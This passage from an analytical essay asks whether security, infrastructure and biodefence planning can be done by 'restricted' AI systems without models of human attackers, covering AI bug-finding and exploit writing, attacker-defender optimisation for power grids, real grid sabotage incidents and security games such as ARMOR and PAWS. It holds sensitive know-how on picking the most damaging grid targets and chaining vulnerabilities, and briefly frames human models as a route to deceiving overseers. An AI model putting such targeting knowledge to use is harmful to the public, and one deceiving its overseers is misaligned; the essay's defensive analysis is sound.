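Fuzzing may work better when a model first writes rules into the program that the program should obey. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes Code-Augur, in which an AI agent adds its assumptions about the program as explicit checks, and a fuzzer is then rewarded for coming closer to breaking one. The paper reports that Code-Augur found between 34% and 370% more bugs than other leading AI systems, including ATLANTIS. An agent can also take the rules from a program's documentation. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for Python that reads a module's code and documentation,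 infers what should always hold, and writes tests that look for counterexamples.

All of these methods require knowing what the software is meant to do, but they require knowing very little about attackers. A restricted system could learn what a compression program should do from the published technical standard. An expenses system might have a rule that managers can approve anybody's claims except their own. Engineering knowledge can't reveal this rule, so the accounts department has to write it down. A restricted system could then search for ways around the rule without knowing that managers sometimes steal.

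### Which of 38,000 should someone fix first?

After filing more than 500 bug reports in a month, Keles (2026) wondered in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* whether the bugs mattered if billions of people had never run into them. Ranking bugs by how often people run into them is sensible for reliability, but it can be badly wrong for security, because an attacker looks for the case that nobody meets by accident. Only a maliciously crafted video, for example, would have triggered the FFmpeg flaw. A security ranking therefore has to start from the fact that attackers exist.

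Part of the work is still engineering. CVSS, the standard severity score, depends mainly on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether they need to log in first, and how much damage they can do. Whether a flaw is exploitable is also a technical question, and one way to answer it is to try to exploit the flaw. Carlini and colleagues describe a buffer overflow in the FreeBSD operating system that they might have dismissed on the assumption that a stack canary would stop any attack. Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit, which showed that the compiler had left the canary out of that function. One drawback is that whoever ranks bugs this way ends up with a collection of working attacks.

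Severity scores also depend on who gives them. Carlini and colleagues had human contractors review 198 of the model's reports, and the contractors chose the same grade in 89% of cases. In a larger check in May, reviewers looked at 1,752 bugs that the model had rated high or critical and agreed that 62.4% were high or critical. Garrity found that, among ledger entries rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had put 91.5% in the top two grades and the maintainers 51.3%. The samples differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But maintainers know which features and settings people use, and a model that reads only the code may not.

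Scoring each bug separately can also miss what several bugs do together. Microsoft has prioritised critical and important findings, and ProPublica found no mention of low-severity ones in the company's internal plans. Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic and former chief AI officer at the NSA, warned that an attacker can chain four minor flaws into a serious one. Microsoft replied that its assessments have long considered chaining. Mythos Preview has built chains of up to four vulnerabilities against the Linux kernel. Finding chains is a large search problem that depends on what each flaw permits, and a restricted system might be very good at it.

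Engineering can't predict which flaws attackers will use. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) takes the figure in its title from VulnCheck's research. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, out of what must have been tens of thousands in total. A maintainer who knew which flaws attackers would use could safely leave most of the others for later. Google attributes the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers who quickly turn known, high-risk flaws into attacks, and suspects that they use AI to compare a program before and after a patch. So for anyone who hasn't installed a fix yet, the bug can become more urgent on the day the fix comes out.

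Security teams already have a forecast of this kind. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, run by an international association of incident-response teams, estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. It is trained on records of past attacks, so it is a simple model of attackers' behaviour. The US government also publishes a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. People can give a restricted system the forecast or the list as a column of numbers, just as they can give it a ranking of targets.

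Toolmakers are also adding this kind of knowledge. In May, Anthropic began offering qualifying customers' security teams, on request, a tool that it and its partners had used with Mythos Preview. The tool maps likely targets in a program and uses them to direct the model's search. OpenSSF tells developers to prepare a threat model before they start.

### Would it work without human text?

The language models that found these bugs learned from human writing, so they are not restricted systems. Mythos Preview became able to find and exploit vulnerabilities through general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Carlini and colleagues didn't train it specifically for either task. Nobody knows which part of its training produced the skill, so its success doesn't show whether a restricted system would do as well.

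Human text could help in at least two ways. Source code contains many hints about its purpose, such as a function called `check_password` or a comment saying that only administrators should reach this point. A model trained on millions of bug reports may also have learned where programmers tend to make mistakes, for instance at the last item of a list or in code added in a hurry. A system that predicts programmers' mistakes has a model of humans, though not of attackers. However, fuzzers have found thousands of vulnerabilities without using any human text, and the conflict in FFmpeg was between two numbers.

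An experiment could separate these possibilities. Developers would train three models of the same size. The first would learn from ordinary data. The second would learn only from mathematics, hardware manuals, technical standards and code without comments or meaningful names. The third would lose as much text as the second, but at random, to show how much of any difference came simply from having less to learn from. All three would then look for bugs that people discovered after the training data ended, with several hundred bugs in each of three groups:

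- memory errors, with AddressSanitizer as the oracle
- logic bugs, with the broken rule supplied in formal notation
- logic bugs, with no rule supplied

The developers would also have to test whether the second model could predict people's choices, because it might learn more about people from code and manuals than anyone intended.

If the second model matched the third on the first two groups and fell behind only on the last, it would lack knowledge of the software's purpose, which people can write down. If it also fell behind on memory errors, the third model would have learned something about finding bugs from human writing that is much harder to supply.

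As an easier first test, researchers could take the 21 bugs from Anthropic's comparison, remove the comments from the code, replace every name with a meaningless one, and run today's models again. A large drop in performance would show that the models rely on what programmers wrote for each other. A small drop would be harder to interpret, because the models would still have everything they learned from human text in training.

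## Why is infrastructure built to survive accidents still open to attack?

Parts of power grids, pipelines and telephone networks fail all the time, and engineers have become very good at keeping the service running by adding spare parts. They use probabilities to work out how many they need. If each of two pumps has a 1% chance of being out of order on a given day, and the pumps fail independently, the chance that both are out is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. This calculation doesn't help against an attacker, because somebody who wants to stop the water will disable both pumps on the same day.

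### A town with ten power lines

Suppose a town uses 100 megawatts (MW) of power. Two supply lines run from a power station to the main substation, and either one can carry the full load. From the substation, two lines run to each of four districts. Each district uses 25 MW, which either of its lines can carry alone. Every line is out of service 1% of the time, independently of the others.

A district goes dark if both supply lines are out or if both of its own lines are out. Each happens 0.01% of the time, so on average the town loses about 0.02% of its power, or 0.02 MW.

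| What happens to the ten lines | Power lost |
|---|---|
| They fail by chance | 0.02 MW on average |
| Somebody cuts any one line | 0 MW |
| Somebody cuts two lines at random | 4.4 MW on average |
| Somebody cuts the worst two lines | 100 MW |

There are 45 possible pairs of lines. Losing both lines does no harm for 40 of the pairs, blacks out one district for four, and blacks out the whole town for one. An attacker with a map chooses that last pair and causes 5,000 times the average loss from accidents. If better maintenance made the lines fail half as often, the average loss from accidents would fall to a quarter, but the worst attack would still cut off 100 MW.

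Accidents aren't always independent either, since a storm can bring down two lines that share the same towers. If 5% of one line's outages also take out the other, both are out at least five times as often as you'd expect from multiplying their separate outage probabilities. Reliability engineers look for such shared causes, but an attacker can create one for parts that have nothing else in common.

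### The N-1 rule

Grid operators have a rule for accidents, called N-1. A grid with N components in service must keep supplying everyone within safe limits after any one of them fails. To check this, a computer removes one component from a model of the grid, recalculates the flow of power, looks for overloaded lines, and then does the same for the next component. If a failure would cause an overload, the operators adjust the output of power stations in advance. According to *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006), an operator may solve such a model thousands of times a day.

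The town with ten lines satisfies N-1. The rule assumes that failures come one at a time and that operators can prepare for the next before it happens. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a line in Britain, and a wind farm, a gas power station and many small generators lost output at almost the same time. The grid operator had 1,000 MW in reserve, enough for the largest single loss it expected, but the grid lost nearly 1,900 MW. Automatic equipment cut off about 1.1 million customers to save the rest of the grid.

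Operators could check larger combinations of failures, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 single failures to check, 499,500 pairs, and about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. Finding the most harmful set of ten requires a better method than trying them all.

### Do attackers go for the hubs?

One shortcut is to assume that attackers will remove the parts with the most connections. Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), simulated such attacks on two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one kind, all nodes had roughly the same number of links. The other was scale-free, meaning most nodes had one or two links and a few hubs had very many.

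Removing 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random had no effect on the average distance between the remaining nodes, because nearly all the lost nodes had few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled the distance, and removing about 18% this way made the network fall apart. In the network with more evenly spread links, it made little difference how the nodes were chosen, and the network fell apart after losing about 28% of them.

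Albert and colleagues then tested a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing a random 2.5% of the nodes did not change the average distance between nodes, but removing the best-connected 2.5%, about 155 nodes, more than tripled it. They concluded that hubs make networks like the Internet very tolerant of errors but also badly exposed to attack.

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, objected that engineers don't build the Internet this way. A router, a machine that forwards traffic, can handle only so much data, so it can have a few fast connections or many slow ones. Engineers put the fast connections in the core. The routers with the most links tend to sit near the edge, where they collect traffic from homes and offices, so destroying one mainly cuts off the customers connected to it. Two networks can therefore have the same number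 of links at every node and still respond to an attack in opposite ways.

Several of the same researchers criticised the map as well, in *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs*. Each node on this type of map is a whole organisation's network, such as the telephone company Sprint's, and each link is a business relationship. Sprint had equipment in many cities, so a single physical attack could not knock out its whole network.

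The mathematics of Albert and colleagues holds for the networks they simulated, but Doyle and colleagues have the better case about the Internet. Resolving the dispute required knowledge of routers, not attackers. Yet *Graph Metrics for Internet Robustness* (2021), a survey of ways to measure how well a network holds up, still uses "attack" to mean removing the nodes with the most links unless it specifies otherwise. A defender who relies on this shortcut protects the network from an attacker who chooses targets the same way, but Brown and colleagues warn that a real attacker may be smarter.

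### Three decisions in a row

Brown and colleagues, who worked at the US Naval Postgraduate School, replaced the shortcut with a calculation. It has three decisions, made in this order:

1. The defender chooses which parts to protect, within a budget.
2. The attacker sees that choice and destroys the most harmful set of unprotected parts, up to a fixed number.
3. The operator runs whatever is left as cheaply as possible. The cost includes a penalty for every customer left without power.

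Write w for the protected parts, x for the attacked parts, y for the flow through each line, and c for the costs. The problem is then

min over w, max over x, min over y, of c·y

The innermost part is a model of a grid, much like the one operators use for N-1. It is hard to combine with the attacker's decision because the attacker pushes the cost up while the operator pushes it down. To combine them, Brown and colleagues first leave a destroyed line in the model but make it so expensive that the operator would never use it. They then replace the operator's cost-minimising problem with a maximising problem that has the same answer, which a standard theorem guarantees exists for problems of this type. Both decisions are now maximising problems, so ordinary software can solve them together.

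To find the best defence, the software starts with some defence and works out the worst attack on it. It adds this attack to a list, finds the defence that does best against the whole list, and works out the worst attack on that defence. It repeats these steps until the new attack would do no more harm to the latest defence than the worst attack already on the list.

Brown and colleagues tried this on a standard test grid with 69 power lines. The attacker could cut four lines, the defender could protect eight, and each undelivered megawatt-hour cost $1,000.

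| Defence | Cost of the worst attack, per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $915,023 |
| Protect the four lines in the worst attack, then choose the other four as well as possible | $538,192 |
| The best eight lines | $421,028 |

A sensible person without a computer might choose the plan in the middle row, which costs 28% more than the best plan. The best plan protects only two of the four lines hit in the original attack. Losing the other two was dangerous mainly in combination with losing the protected pair, and the attacker's next choice of targets doesn't include them.

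This calculation represents the attacker only as the "max". It assumes perfect knowledge of the grid and no mistakes, and it leaves out grievances and habits. Brown and colleagues argue that this is prudent, because a less competent attacker can only do less damage. This attacker may also be fairly realistic. In about 70 cases, they had teams of military officers study real infrastructure using only public sources, which often held everything needed to plan a devastating attack. Keeping the map secret may not help much, since *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks* reports that attackers without a map of the whole network can sometimes do almost as much harm as those with one.

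This is a good job for a restricted system. It would need a description of the grid, the equations for power flow, the penalty for an outage, a list of the parts an attacker could destroy, and a maximum number of attacks. The last two are capability knowledge, and people can type them in. Brown and colleagues suggest ten simultaneous attacks on substations in one region as a cautious limit, and recommend solving the problem for a range of numbers if the right one is uncertain. An attacker who doesn't want to cause maximum damage can't cause more than the calculated damage, though a defender who knew what such an attacker wanted might spend the money better. The output would include a list of the most damaging targets, so its owners would have to guard it as carefully as the grid.

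In 2006 the method could solve only modest grids when it included all three decisions. Alderson, Brown and colleagues (2011) applied the method to a transport network in *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense*.

### What happened in real attacks

Just after 1:30 a.m. on 16 April 2013, somebody began firing a rifle at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. The shots disabled 17 large transformers, and repairs took almost a month. Demand was low at that hour and the utility rerouted power, so there was no large blackout. But according to a federal analysis reported by the Wall Street Journal the following year, losing nine particular substations out of about 55,000 on a hot summer day could have blacked out most of the United States.

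In The Insider's *Coordinated attacks on energy infrastructure could cause major regional outages in Germany* (2026), Martin Braun, director of the energy research institute Fraunhofer IEE, says there is no meaningful threshold of substations or megawatts at which the German grid would collapse. The outcome depends more on which parts fail, whether they fail together, and how the grid is running at the time. Braun thinks sabotage could cause long regional outages, but that a nationwide blackout would be much harder to cause. An engineer quoted in O'Keeffe's *Ireland could face 'total blackout' after coordinated power grid sabotage, expert warns* (2026) was less confident about Ireland, which has a far smaller grid.

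In January 2026, arsonists set fire to cables near a power station in Berlin. According to The Insider, 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses lost power, some for four days. On 1 September, a suspected attack caused a short circuit near a substation in the Rhineland and knocked out five power plant units with a combined capacity of 4,200 MW, but The Insider's *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid sabotage case* (2026) reports that no consumers lost power. The continental European grid holds enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so it may have withstood a larger loss than it was designed for, although the units may not all have been running at full power.

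Officials at first couldn't rule out a foreign power. By the end of that week the interior minister was blaming a single climate activist, according to ABC News' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026). The reserves worked without anyone knowing who was responsible. But knowing the motive would have helped in choosing which sites to guard, because the suspect's letters opposed fossil fuels and the known targets were lines and substations serving coal plants.

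The attacks on Ukraine's grid are harder to include in the calculation. On 23 December 2015, hackers who had spent months inside the computers of three electricity distributors used the companies' own controls to open circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. A year later, malware opened the breakers at a substation near Kyiv and cut the city's electricity consumption by about a fifth for roughly an hour.

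A model that lists lines and transformers as targets would have missed the 2015 attack, because no equipment had to break for the lights to go out. An attacker with a single stolen login could switch off dozens of substations that had no physical part in common. The model also assumes that the operator can make the best use of whatever equipment still works. In 2015 the hackers locked the operators out of their control computers and wiped some of the machines, so crews had to drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand. An engineer could add to the model a shared control system that the attacker can seize and a limit on how the operator can respond. But somebody has to think of these possibilities first, which takes knowledge of computer networks as well as power lines.

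A cyberattack on a single plant is much easier to absorb, because losing one small plant is well within what N-1 allows for. Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* (2026) reports that hackers linked to Iran shut a small British power plant for four days, but that officials said the wider grid was never in danger.

### Who decides how strong the attacker is?

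Cryptographers can assume an enormously powerful attacker, since each extra bit in a key doubles the work of guessing it and adds almost no work for the defender. In physical defence, a third supply line for the town might cost millions and would only force the attacker to cut one more line. The result of the calculation therefore depends heavily on the attacker's budget, which someone has to choose.

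Nuclear regulators define an attacker that power plants must be able to defeat, which they call the design basis threat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a general description that includes vehicle bombs, cyberattacks, and well-trained attackers who are willing to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from an employee. Officials keep the exact numbers and weapons secret and base them on intelligence about what terrorists have done and could do. Power companies then design fences, barriers and guard forces to defeat that attacker, and mock attackers test each plant at least once every three years.

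An engineer or a restricted system can design for the threat the regulator specifies without knowing who might attack or why. The regulator also decides where the company's responsibility ends. US rules don't require a nuclear plant to withstand an attack by an enemy state, because defending against that is the government's job.

The specified threat can be wrong. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had revised the threat that nuclear plants must be able to defend against after the attacks of September 2001. The NRC's staff had proposed including certain weapons, the industry objected, and the final version left some of them out. The auditors thought this made it appear that the NRC had considered what plants could reasonably defend against, instead of only what terrorists might bring.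 A restricted system given only the final version could not tell whether it left out weapons that terrorists might bring.

Grid owners in the United States now divide the work in a similar way. After the Metcalf attack, regulators required them to identify the substations whose loss could make the grid unstable, which is an engineering task. Owners must then assess possible physical attacks on those sites, considering past attacks on similar sites and any warnings from intelligence agencies.

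### Protection against accidents and attacks alike

Some improvements help against both accidents and attacks. The table compares adding a third supply line to the town's grid with burying one of the existing two so deep that no attacker can reach it. The buried line still breaks down 1% of the time.

| | Average loss by chance | Worst two cuts | Worst three cuts | Worst four cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
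| Original grid | 0.02 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Third supply line | 0.01 MW | 25 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| One supply line buried | 0.02 MW | 25 MW | 25 MW | 50 MW |

The third line halves the loss from accidents and works as well as burial against two cuts, but it does nothing against three. An owner who doubts that anyone will attack can still justify buying the third line. The buried line helps only if an attack comes, and how much it helps depends on how many cuts the attacker can make.

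Other measures help a system recover from accidents but make it easier to attack. Remote-controlled breakers let a grid company restore power after a storm without sending out a crew, but the hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid could control them too. Cutting waste from a supply chain can also make it more vulnerable. Brown and colleagues point out that a perfectly efficient distribution network has exactly one route to each customer, so breaking any link cuts somebody off. They found that adding a few alternative routes, or putting spare capacity in better places, can fix much of this at little expense.

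Infrastructure can in principle be protected against an attacker who can strike any number of targets. In a study of part of the US oil reserve in Louisiana, Brown and colleagues found that destroying just the two storage sites would stop all output. Guarding everything within ten miles of each site would preserve three quarters of the capacity, however many other parts an attacker destroyed. This worst-case guarantee requires no estimate of the number of attacks, but it assumes that the guards succeed.

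The same guarantee for the town would mean burying half of its lines, including one supply line and one line to each district. Buried high-voltage lines usually cost several times as much as overhead ones. Even with those lines buried, an attacker could attack the power station or the substation. Brown and colleagues add that owners have little financial reason to pay for such protection, and suggest subsidies, tax changes or new regulation.

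Faster repairs are often a better use of the money. Braun recommends spare equipment, secure communications and regular practice in restoring power, since large components can take a long time to replace. If the whole town loses power for four days, it goes without 9,600 megawatt-hours. Spares and a trained crew that can restore power in six hours would cut that to 600, whether a flood or rifle fire caused the outage.

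## Is planning for the worst case enough, or must defenders know what attackers want?

Burying a power line protects the same spot every day, but a guard can be somewhere different each night. If the guard's movements are random, an attacker who watches for a month learns how often the guard visits each site, but not where the guard will be tonight.

### Two sites and one guard

Suppose an electricity company has a control building, a yard full of copper cable, and one guard who can watch only one of the two sites each night. If the guard is elsewhere, the company loses 9 from an attack on the control building and 3 from an attack on the yard. If the guard is at the site, the attack fails and the company loses nothing.

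Let p be the probability that the guard is at the control building. The expected loss is 9(1 − p) if the attacker goes to the building and 3p if the attacker goes to the yard. Raising p lowers the first loss and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. That happens at p = 75%, where both are 2.25. This is the minimax strategy, which minimises the maximum expected loss. The company needs to know only its own losses to find it. The strategy guarantees an average loss of no more than 2.25 wherever the attacker goes, though the company can still lose 9 on a single night.

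Suppose the likely attacker is a thief who would gain 4 from the yard, 1 from the building, and nothing from a site with a guard. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to a probability of guarding each site, and the attacker observes these probabilities before picking the best target. Under the minimax plan, the guard spends three nights in four at the building, so the thief expects 3 from the yard and 0.25 from the building and would choose the yard.

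The company can do better by moving the guard to the yard more often, as long as the thief still slightly prefers the yard. The thief is indifferent when 1 − p = 4p, or p = 20%. If the guard is at the building just over 20% of the time, the thief goes to the yard and the expected loss is about 0.6, which is 73% lower than it would be if the company didn't know what the thief wants.

If the attacker is a saboteur who wants to do as much harm as possible, the same plan loses 7.2. If the chance of a saboteur is s, the expected loss between p = 20% and p = 75% is 3p(1 − s) + 9(1 − p)s. This is a straight line in p, so one of the two ends is always best. The plan for the thief has the lower expected loss if s is below a quarter, and the minimax plan does if s is above it. The company should therefore act on its knowledge of the attacker's goal only if it is at least 75% sure the attacker is a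 thief.

### Random checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles airport used to alternate their vehicle checkpoints, a pattern that a patient observer could learn. In August 2007 they began scheduling the checkpoints with ARMOR, a program described in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009). That November they also began using it to assign dog teams to the eight terminals.

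ARMOR solves a Stackelberg game with several types of attacker, such as terrorists, smugglers and petty criminals. Each type has its own table of payoffs, which reflect the damage an attack could do and the chance that a checkpoint would catch the attacker. That chance is set lower for busy roads, because officers miss more in heavy traffic. Even a terrorist who gets caught may benefit from the publicity, so the attacker's gains don't always equal the police's losses. The program finds the best probabilities for placing checkpoints, assuming each attacker chooses their best target, and uses them to draw a random schedule. Officers can override the schedule when they have information that the program lacks.

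Measured by these payoffs, three dog teams assigned by ARMOR did better than six teams sent to terminals with equal probability. On one Friday, the three teams scored 1.37 and the six scored −1.47. In a test with two attacker types, the best checkpoint probabilities stayed the same as the chance of meeting either type varied from 10% to 90%. The airport police could therefore tolerate much more uncertainty than the electricity company about who was coming, as long as they had each type's payoffs right.

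Evidence from the airport itself is weaker. Officers made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people with weapons in their cars, but Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment. Attacks on airports are also so rare that a year without one does little to show whether the schedule works.

### Attackers who make mistakes

ARMOR assumes that attackers never choose the second-best target. The electricity company's plan shows why this is risky. With the guard at the building just over 20% of the time, the two sites are almost equally attractive to the thief. A thief who misjudges them slightly will go to the building, and the company will lose 7.2.

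One remedy is to model attackers' mistakes. In the quantal response model, the probability that an attacker picks a target is proportional to e^(λU), where U is the expected gain from that target. If λ is 0, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows, the choice approaches the perfectly rational one. Researchers had estimated λ at 0.76 from an earlier experiment.

An algorithm called MATCH does not use such a model. It allows for any mistake by the attacker, but limits the defender's loss in proportion to how much the mistake hurts the attacker. For each unit of payoff the attacker gives up by choosing the wrong target, the defender may lose at most β more than planned. When β is 0, this is the minimax strategy, and when β is very large, it is the plan for a perfectly rational attacker.

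| Plan for the electricity company | Nights at the building | Loss if the thief picks the yard | Loss if the thief picks the building | Average loss if λ = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 75% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Best against a perfectly rational thief | just over 20% | 0.6 | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 59% | 1.76 | 3.71 | 2.13 |
| Best against a thief with λ = 0.76 | 61% | 1.83 | 3.51 | 2.12 |

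The plan that looked best does worst against such an error-prone thief, and knowing the thief's goals improves on minimax by at most about 6%. MATCH achieves nearly all of that improvement without an estimate of λ, but it still needs the thief's payoffs. It can therefore replace knowledge of the thief's behaviour but not of the thief's goals.

### MATCH against models of behaviour

*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) compared MATCH with the best plan under quantal response. In the experiment, 363 people recruited online played 8,823 games as attackers. Players saw the rewards and penalties at each of eight gates, and the probability that one of three guards would be there, then chose a gate to attack. They could earn a bonus that depended on their results.

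Across 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and quantal response in 6, with no clear difference in the other 52. The researchers had not tuned MATCH and used a β of 1. The quantal response model failed to fit the players' choices in 83 of the 100 cases. The researchers then re-estimated λ separately for 15 of the cases where MATCH had done better and got values from 0.01 to 1.39. MATCH still did better than quantal response with these new values in 8 of the 15, with no clear difference in the other 7.

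This looked like a strong result for defenders who don't want to model people. A year later Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, showed that the problem was the particular model. They kept the random element of quantal response but dropped the assumption that people calculate expected gains. In their model, SUQR (subjective utility quantal response), a target's appeal is a weighted sum:

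−9.85 × probability of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

The penalty is a negative number. The weights came from just 33 people playing ten games. Under these weights, ten extra percentage points of guarding deter people about as much as losing 2.7 points of reward. SUQR fitted the choices in 51% of the earlier payoff sets, compared with 8% for plain quantal response.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested plans based on SUQR against MATCH on 22 sets of payoffs, in experiments with 547 participants and 11,102 games.

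| Who played the attacker | Targets | SUQR better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 8 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Israeli intelligence experts | 8 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, original weights | 24 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, re-estimated weights | 24 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The 27 experts are the participants here most like professional attackers, but SUQR's lead of six wins to three against them is weak evidence because it could easily be luck. The experts were not perfectly rational either. SUQR's plans beat the plans of the algorithm inside ARMOR in all 22 cases, 19 of them significantly. Once the researchers gave MATCH SUQR's weights and used the model to tune β, MATCH also nearly caught up with SUQR against the online workers, losing by five to three. The information about people therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

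These counts probably overstate how often the choice matters in practice, because the researchers picked payoffs for which the methods recommended different plans. Milind Tambe and Sarit Kraus worked on ARMOR and on both experiments, so the comparison is not between the work of independent teams. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* reports a separate experiment in which SUQR also did better than plain quantal response. Later work on repeated games, where attackers learn from their earlier successes, found that SUQR could serve defenders very badly because it assumes people perceive probabilities accurately.

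Researchers have since applied the idea to computer networks. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) reports that allowing for quantal response makes a defence less sensitive to errors about the attacker. But its value of λ comes from research on physical security, and nobody has yet estimated λ from real hackers in this setting.

### What rangers found

Wildlife parks, unlike airports, have a long record of attacks. PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), another of Tambe's projects, predicts where poachers will set snares and plans patrols to find them. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that PAWS began in 2014 with SUQR. Researchers later turned to decision trees, which split the map by features such as the distance to a river or village. *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) describes a one-month trial in Uganda in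 which rangers found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) adds that rangers found more that month than in 91% of past months.

Comparing results with past months can mislead, because staffing and the price of ivory also change. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) describes better trials, in which researchers chose areas with high, medium and low predicted risk and didn't tell the rangers which was which. In the first trial, at Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, rangers found poaching in 14 of 42 high-risk square kilometres, 5 of 40 medium-risk ones and none of 36 low-risk ones. They walked about the same distance per square kilometre in the high-risk and low-risk areas. They also removed over a thousand snares in a month, compared with the usual two or three hundred.

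These trials show that the predictions are informative, but not that the patrols reduced poaching or did better than a minimax plan would have. Kong and colleagues point out that heavy patrolling in one square can push poachers into the next. They train their model on at most three years of records, because older ones predict current poaching poorly, and they warn against pooling data from different parks.

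Researchers now combine prediction with worst-case planning. The planner in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* gives less credit to patrols in squares where the prediction is uncertain, which raised the expected detection of snares by an average of 30% in calculations. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) combines similar caution with a more flexible model of poachers. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) reports that developers had built PAWS into software that rangers already used around the world.

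### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

Government agencies have often used a much simpler method to rank targets. The US Department of Homeland Security multiplied the probability of an attack (threat) by the probability that it would succeed (vulnerability) and the damage it would do (consequence). The department used similar estimates in its bioterrorism risk assessment.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between the three numbers and can't show how best to divide a budget. The formula also treats an intelligent opponent's choice as a fixed probability. Suppose the electricity company expects a copper thief and puts the threat at 100% for the yard and zero for the building. If it follows the formula, it sends the guard to the yard every night. The thief notices and settles for the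 building, and the company loses 9, the worst result possible. Cox recommended planning against the attacker's best response instead, as in the calculations for power grids.

In 2010 Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the formula as a useful first indicator of risk. They saw no fundamental difference between conditioning probabilities on what is known about terrorists and on what is known about floods or machinery. Brown and Cox replied with counterexamples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). In one, an attacker reads the defender's ranking and always picks the middle option, which makes any ranking wrong.

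Another of their examples works even if the ranking stays secret. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from both to 200,000 each. Under the formula, the defender spends the whole budget on B because it is more likely to succeed. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Overall, defending only against B leaves 180,000 expected deaths, while splitting the budget leaves 144,000. To choose the split, the defender needs to know only that the attacker might learn whether B will work, not what the attacker learns.

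Ezell answered that toy examples don't prove that the alternative would work at full scale, and that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox responded that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and that analysts can't consider facts they don't have. They also cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts predicted political events no better than chance. That evidence is weaker now, because Tetlock's later tournaments found forecasters who did much better, though they weren't predicting the actions of opponents who could read the forecasts.

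Brown and Cox are right about the formula. A National Academies review of the department's methods also cited Cox when it warned that misusing such tools can sometimes invalidate the results. But Brown and Cox's example still depends on knowing the attacker's goal, because it assumes that the attacker cares only about succeeding. Ezell was right that somebody has to supply such judgements.

### When is the worst case affordable?

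The electricity company could hire a second guard and watch both sites every night, without needing to know who might attack. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the guard's price, measured in the same units as the losses. If the second guard costs less than 0.6 per expected attack, the company should hire one even if it knows the thief is perfectly rational, so knowing the attacker's goal is worth nothing. Above 0.6, that knowledge saves money, up to 1.65 per attack when the guard costs 2.25 or more. For cryptographers, the equivalent of a second guard is a longer key, which is at the cheap end of this scale.

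Park managers at Srepok had 72 rangers in teams of eight to cover about 3,750 square kilometres, which is more than 400 per team. Managers with so few rangers have to rank squares for patrol, and a ranking that ignores poachers would waste many patrols. Each mistake in the ranking does limited harm, and managers can correct it using what the next patrols find. Defenders of a nuclear plant can't count on correcting their mistakes after an attack, and there are too few such attacks to learn from. Where a single successful attack would be intolerable, defenders have good reason to pay for protection against the worst case first, then use what they know about attackers' goals to divide the rest of the budget.

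A restricted system could run ARMOR's calculation, since people supply the payoffs as numbers. SUQR's three weights are also numbers, but they predict how people will choose, so a planner that uses them contains a tiny human model. The PAWS planner does too, because it needs an estimate of how the chance of finding a snare changes with each extra kilometre of patrol, which depends partly on how poachers react. Such a model would be of little use for deceiving an overseer, but a strict ban on human models would still exclude it. The planner would then have to work from a fixed risk map that people update as the poachers move.

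## Can biodefence work without guessing which pathogen an attacker would choose?

Stockpiling the wrong vaccine is harder to correct than sending park rangers to the wrong square, which managers can fix on the next patrol. A government may discover its mistake only when people are already ill, and developing the right vaccine takes months at best. Even the Covid vaccines, which arrived faster than any before them, reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

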